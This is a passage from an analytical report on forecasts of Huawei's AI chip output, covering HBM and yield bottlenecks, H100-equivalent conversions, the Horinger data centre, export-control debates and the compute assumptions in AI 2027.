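Officials haven't published the calculation behind "a few million". The figure may come from an estimate of logic capacity that ignored memory. Patel and colleagues had calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every available die. The figure may instead come from counting each TSMC die as an accelerator. A 910C uses two dies, so the 2 to 3 million in the die bank would make at most 1.5 million 910Cs, and Huawei had already used many of those dies.

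Nvidia made the strongest case for allowing sales. In the report reviewed by The Wire China, it argued that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand", and that Huawei's sales would soar if Nvidia stayed out of China. Nvidia expected SMIC to have made more than 700,000 910Cs in total by the end of 2026 and to be making 50,000 a month by then. Although Nvidia had the most to gain from a high estimate, it did not forecast that SMIC would make a few million 910Cs in a year.

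Nvidia's report contained no new modelling and drew on outside estimates, including those of CSIS, SemiAnalysis and Wall Street firms, so it doesn't independently support them. Lennart Heim told The Wire China that Huawei would hardly have gone to TSMC if it could have made that many chips at home. That is good evidence of a shortage while Huawei was buying those dies, but weaker evidence about SMIC's capacity in 2026.

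Events have partly tested Nvidia's warning. Beijing has mostly kept Nvidia out of the market, and by July 2026 "very few" H200s had reached China, Kessler told Congress, according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output has nearly doubled, but Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't meet demand, Peddie reported. A company in that position sells as many chips as it can make, so a rival's absence gives it little extra volume in the short run. Nvidia's argument is stronger over several years, because higher profits and guaranteed customers could help Huawei expand.

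Supporters of controls made mistakes too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited public estimates that American firms would produce at least 50 times as much AI computing power as Chinese producers in 2026. Epoch AI's figures put Nvidia's output at 26 times Huawei's. American firms together would have to make the equivalent of 44 million H100s, nearly twice Nvidia's total, to produce 50 times as much as Huawei, and even more to produce 50 times as much as all Chinese chipmakers. The fiftyfold estimate therefore probably understated Chinese production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* has been more accurate so far. It forecast that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's estimates give 3.8%.

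The U.S. government's estimates of Huawei's output rose as its policy on export controls loosened. In June 2025, when officials were defending the controls, they estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips. In December, when they were loosening the controls, they estimated a few million. New intelligence could explain some of the change, but no known event in those six months would have raised Huawei's expected output tenfold.

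### Five kinds of error

These misses fall into five kinds. The last column gives evidence that was available when the forecast appeared, or soon afterwards.

| Kind of error | Example | Direction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong maker | Crediting SMIC with all Ascends | Too high for SMIC | TechInsights' 910B teardown, October 2024 |
| Ignored stock | 200,000 Ascends in 2025, if officials left out TSMC dies | Too low | Officials' own count of more than 2 million dies |
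| Capacity mistaken for output | "A few million" 910Cs in 2026 | Too high | The shortage of HBM |
| Fixed bottleneck assumed | Fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | Too low | Huawei's roadmap, published later that month |
| Slow ramp extrapolated | Reassurance from the lack of 7 nm volume in 2023 | Too low | Usual rates of yield improvement |

A forecast can contain one of these errors and still give a good total. Mizuho expected more than 700,000 Ascends and named SMIC's yield of about 30% as the weak point. TechNode then reported that SMIC was mass-producing the 910C and that the low yield significantly limited shipments. But Huawei had enough TSMC dies to supply most or all of that year's Ascends, and Patel and colleagues thought memory was the limit. Checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the mistake, because at a 30% yield SMIC could have supplied 700,000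 910Cs from about 4,900 wafers a month, well within its capacity.

Ignoring a stockpile makes a forecast too low, but treating it as a yearly supply makes the next forecast too high. Huawei can use each die only once, so Nvidia came close to the second error when it presented the TSMC stockpile as part of Huawei's ability to serve the world. Attribution can also go wrong in the opposite direction, as when commentators took the TSMC dies as proof that SMIC couldn't make advanced AI chips.

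Readers of today's figures are most likely to make the opposite of the 2023 mistake, by assuming that a fast rise in output will continue. Huawei's estimated output rose from 800,000 Ascends to 1.5 million in a year, but 430,000 of the 2026 units use the old foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out by the end of the year. Those units account for about 40% of Huawei's 2026 computing power, and Huawei will have to replace them in 2027 before its output can grow.

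## What the uncertainty means for forecasting AI capability

People who forecast AI capability mostly care about the number of Ascends because it helps them predict which models Chinese companies could train, how many users those companies could serve, and when. A factor-of-two error in estimating Huawei's output leaves some of these predictions unchanged and shifts others by more than a year.

### From accelerators to H100-equivalents

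Analysts convert accelerator counts into H100-equivalents because chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed in FP8, an 8-bit number format, by the H100's 1,979 teraflops (trillion operations a second). The Ascend 950 reaches about 1,000 teraflops, so it counts as about half an H100. The 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in FP16, a 16-bit format, where the H100 reaches 989 teraflops. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the 910C at about 0.76 of an H100.

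Arithmetic speed usually limits training, but Epoch AI cautions that converting between chips by arithmetic speed is less accurate for other work. Generating answers depends more on memory bandwidth, which is 3.35 terabytes a second on an H100. The table converts Epoch AI's 2026 production mix by both measures.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | H100s per chip, by arithmetic | H100s per chip, by bandwidth |
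|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 1.19 |
| Total in H100-equivalents | | about 870,000 | about 1,150,000 |

The arithmetic total is within 2% of Epoch AI's published 880,000. The bandwidth total is a third higher, mostly because of the 950DT, which has half an H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more bandwidth.

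### From sales to working clusters

Cottier and Bye assume four months between an accelerator's sale and its deployment in a data centre. If SMIC takes eight months to turn a wafer into a packaged Ascend, as JP Morgan estimated, a wafer started in December 2026 will begin useful work around December 2027. Forecasters who count this year's wafer capacity toward this year's AI models are therefore about a year early.

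Data-centre buildings and electricity supply are a poor guide to how many AI chips a country has. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 24 GW of data-centre capacity in China and notes that published estimates differ fifteenfold. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt of power for computing. At that density, 24 GW would hold 11 million H100-equivalents, roughly ten times what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, so most of the capacity must be doing ordinary computing or standing empty.

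The same density can help test claims about single sites. James (2026) reports in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, has finished a 1 GW data centre that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. Filling it at Horinger's density would take about 476,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's 2026 output. So the site probably won't be full for some time, even if some of its chips come from Huawei's rivals.

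### Software losses

Even a working cluster reaches only part of its peak speed, because chips wait for data and for one another. Leading AI companies have used Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature, so one H100-equivalent of Ascend chips probably does less work than an actual H100. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the loss.

Software could have a large effect on what a given number of chips can do. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. That nearly fivefold difference is larger than the uncertainty in most of the unit counts. On Huawei's Ascend chips, training has so far gone worse than serving. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back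 to Nvidia.

More recent evidence is better for Huawei. On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028 or even 2027. Epoch AI, however, describes CANN as years behind CUDA. Shan and Patel's published tests measure things like memory delays on a single 950PR, so they don't show how well tens of thousands of Ascends train a model together.

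According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December that Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is good evidence that the chips work in commercial service, but weaker evidence that they work for training, which requires thousands of chips to stay synchronized for weeks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If the claim is true, large training runs on Chinese chips are already possible, and the open question is how efficient they are.

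### Chips that production figures leave out

Huawei's output is only one source of China's computing power. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips by computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure includes Nvidia chips that China bought legally but excludes smuggled ones. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s were smuggled in 2024. According to a later estimate from customs records, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States.

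Neither share includes foreign computers that Chinese companies rent. These amount to about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised by ServerNews. If the 2026 figure is right, Chinese companies are renting more computing power abroad this year than Huawei will produce.

A policy decision on chip sales to China could also affect the country's computing power more than any plausible error in estimates of SMIC's yield. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so those chips equal 28% of Huawei's 2026 output in computing power, though few had arrived by July. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing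 power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

Better algorithms can also make up for a shortage of chips. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories were focused on getting more performance from limited hardware. A laboratory that halves the computing power it needs for a given result gains as much as if Huawei had doubled its chip supply. But AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that such methods leak quickly between companies, so they help American laboratories too.

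### The national ranking

Epoch AI estimates 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei in 2026, which is 3.8% of the 23 million it estimates for Nvidia. The highest share within its confidence intervals is 6%. If Huawei's true figure were twice the estimate, the share would be 7.7%. Huawei would have to make 26 times the estimate to match Nvidia, and none of the past forecasts was off by nearly that much.

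Feith, in a Hudson Institute publication, cites a second estimate, an Institute for Progress forecast of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents from Huawei in 2026 and 6.89 million from the United States. Nvidia's B300 equals about 2.5 H100s, so the Huawei range is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. An error that large would make a forecast of Huawei's sales useless, but both estimates put Huawei far behind the United States.

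Nvidia's lead over Huawei is well enough established that writers can overstate it without readers noticing. CFR wrote that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. But a hundredfold increase on Epoch AI's figure of 530,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei in 2025 would be 53 million, more than twice Nvidia's output in 2026.

### Turning an error in output into an error in time

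Many forecasts ask when China will reach some level of computing power. If output grows by a factor *g* each year and an estimate is wrong by a factor *f*, the predicted date is wrong by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln f}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

An error in estimated output shifts forecast dates more when output is growing slowly. Huawei's output is growing by a factor of about 1.66 a year, from 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 to 880,000 in 2026. At that rate, an estimate that is too low by a factor of two makes the forecast date for reaching a given output 16 months too late. Output that uses only Chinese HBM should grow faster, by a factor of 2.9 a year, from about 120,000 in 2026 to just under a million in 2028. The same error would then make the date only eight months too late.

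### One laboratory and one training run

A national total doesn't show what a single laboratory can do, because no laboratory has all the chips. Cottier and Bye's study of Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, gives a better idea. They estimated each building's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips it held. They estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

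The choice of chips depends on teardowns or leaks, even though the power estimate doesn't. If Epoch AI has the mix or timing of Huawei's sales wrong, Horinger's total will be wrong too.

Suppose a laboratory had all of Horinger to itself and wanted to do a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, attributes a run of about that size to OpenAI in 2024. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FP16 operations a second, so with *N* H100-equivalents working at a fraction *u* of peak speed, the run takes

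$$\text{days} = \frac{3\times10^{26}}{N \times 10^{15} \times u \times 86{,}400}$$

| H100-equivalents at Horinger | Days at 30% of peak | Days at 20% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 36,000 (low end) | 322 | 482 |
| 81,000 (central) | 143 | 214 |
| 141,000 (high end) | 82 | 123 |

Dean uses 30% for leading American companies, and 20% illustrates a software loss on Ascend. If the laboratory had to finish within six months, the run would be possible under the central estimate at 30% but not at 20%. At the low end, it would be impractical at both percentages. Whether this run is possible in 2026 therefore depends on an uncertainty that hardly affected the national ranking.

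The comparison over time is more stable. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so Horinger reached that size two years later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The largest American data centre had passed that level by February 2025, so the lag would grow to about three years.

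### How much service Chinese companies can offer

Errors in estimates of chip supply affect forecasts of how many customers a laboratory can serve more than forecasts of the best model it can train. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies spend only a fraction of their computing power on training frontier models. A Chinese company with fewer chips can still train a competitive model, but it has less computing power left for experiments and for customers.

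Suppose a laboratory expects 100,000 H100-equivalents and reserves 40,000 for training. If supply turns out 20% smaller and the laboratory still reserves 40,000 for training, the capacity for everything else falls by a third, from 60,000 to 40,000. Some of this effect is already visible at the national level. Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

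Forecasts also depend on the unit used to compare chips. DeepSeek's planned data centre with 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would have about 81,000 H100-equivalents measured by arithmetic speed and 191,000 measured by memory bandwidth. A forecaster who used the arithmetic figure to predict how fast it could generate answers might underestimate the speed by a factor of 2.4, before accounting for any software losses.

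### When the bottleneck moves

Epoch AI expects memory to limit Huawei less over time. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese memory makers can supply to Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. By 2028, Huawei's weaker chips would limit it almost as much as its scarce memory.

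The timing depends on whether CXMT expands its HBM production as fast as SemiAnalysis expects. If that expansion slipped by a year, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM in 2028 would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents instead of nearly a million. If it went faster than expected, SMIC's wafer supply could become the limit, and the disputed estimates of yield and advanced capacity would matter again.

### What AI 2027 assumed about China

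*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its chip numbers come from Dean's *Compute Forecast*, which models production at TSMC and SK Hynix in some detail. But the forecast represents China mainly as a share of the world total, and doesn't estimate SMIC's yield or CXMT's memory output.

| Quantity | Dean, April 2025 | Later estimate |
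|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | 18 million | About 20 million |
| Growth of the world stock | 2.25 times a year | 3.3 times a year since 2022 |
| New chips in 2026, in H100-equivalents | 25 million worldwide | 23 million from Nvidia alone |
| Chinese chips' lag behind Nvidia | About three years | Three to four years |
| China's share of computing power | About 12% | Just over 5% owned, about 10% located there |

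The growth rate comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the other later figures are Epoch AI estimates. Dean was close on the quality of Chinese chips but too low on world growth. The 12% share may be too high, although it included some chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. Adding rented capacity to the 10% could close much of the gap.

Huawei's output has little effect on this assumption. Dean expected a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and 12% of that is 12 million. Huawei's production from 2024 to 2026 was about 1.6 million. If it doubled its output again in 2027, the total would be 3.4 million. Even if its true output were twice these figures, Huawei would supply only slightly more than half of the 12 million. The rest would have to come from bought, smuggled or rented foreign chips.

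The close race in the AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario depends at least as much on Beijing pooling its chips as on how many it has. The group's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's computing power at 15% and assumes that a national project uses two-thirds of it, or 10% of the world total. The leading American company has 15% to 20%, which gives it an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times. If China's share were 10% and equally concentrated, the advantage would be 2.3 to 3 times.

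The group also expects Chinese manufacturing to be too slow to matter by 2027, but says China would be in a strong position if the decisive period came in the 2030s. Production evidence therefore matters much more to people with longer timelines. Even under optimistic assumptions about China's memory industry, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects from Nvidia in 2028.

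Some later forecasts rely on these numbers. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's projections, so its agreement with *AI 2027* is not independent confirmation.

### Do the controls bind or only delay?

Supporters of export controls see Huawei's small output as proof that the controls work. They can cite Patel and colleagues, who estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but about 300,000 with Chinese memory alone. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that America must stay ahead in AI and calls chips the most important ingredient. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it competes with Chinese laboratories in developing AI models.

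To support this reading, an analyst needs evidence that the controls caused the shortage. CXMT may also be making little HBM because ordinary memory earns more, or because stacking memory is hard to learn. Good evidence would include unused logic dies piling up at Huawei while it pays smugglers' prices for memory, and output rising whenever foreign memory got through. But the controls can't explain the whole gap with Nvidia. Five million 910Cs would equal about 3.8 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of Nvidia's 2026 output. Without any controls, Huawei could also have used TSMC's newer processes, so its output may have been higher than that.

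Sceptics point out that Huawei's output is up by two-thirds in a year and that China is expanding its production of both logic and memory. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that a Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. That claim is hard to reconcile with Huawei's reported request, more than a year later, that customers find their own memory.

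This reading requires evidence that production is growing on Chinese inputs. In Epoch AI's 2026 mix, accelerators with memory probably made in China account for about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and those with foreign memory account for the other 380,000. If Huawei's output exceeds 880,000 in 2027, with the foreign stockpile gone and little smuggling, the sceptics will have a strong case. If output falls, the growth in their 2026 figures came mostly from using up the stockpile.

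Both sides can be right about the numbers, because they measure different things. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy whose other half is faster American growth, so what matters is the gap between the two countries. The computing power of all AI chips sold is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, so Huawei's share can fall while its output rises. The two sides also disagree about how much a delay matters. The AI Futures Project thinks strict enforcement could delay Chinese chip independence from the early to the late 2030s. Someone who expects the decisive AI systems before 2030 would count that as success, while someone who expects them in 2040 would see only a postponement.

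### Writing a forecast that others can check

Forecasters should give a range for each step, because a single figure hides which step is poorly supported. For Huawei's 2026 output, a reasonable range is 500,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. The lower end uses Epoch AI's mix and assumes no foreign memory, and the upper end is 6% of Nvidia's output. A forecast of what one laboratory could train also needs ranges for software losses and the laboratory's share of the chips.

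Forecasters should also name the bottleneck they assume and what would remove it. Later evidence can contradict a forecast that production will be limited by HBM until CXMT reaches 55,000 wafers a month. If the forecast is only that Huawei will make two million chips, and it turns out wrong, readers can't tell whether the cause was memory, yield or a change in American policy.

Every input to a forecast needs a date. Epoch AI's Huawei estimate appeared in September 2026, before the November report about customers supplying their own memory. The Horinger estimate uses satellite images from August and assumes four months between sale and deployment, so it reflects chips sold by April. Multiplying a yield from early 2025 by wafer capacity for late 2026 doesn't give the output for either period. Forecasters who list the date beside each number can replace old numbers as new evidence arrives without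 rebuilding the whole estimate.
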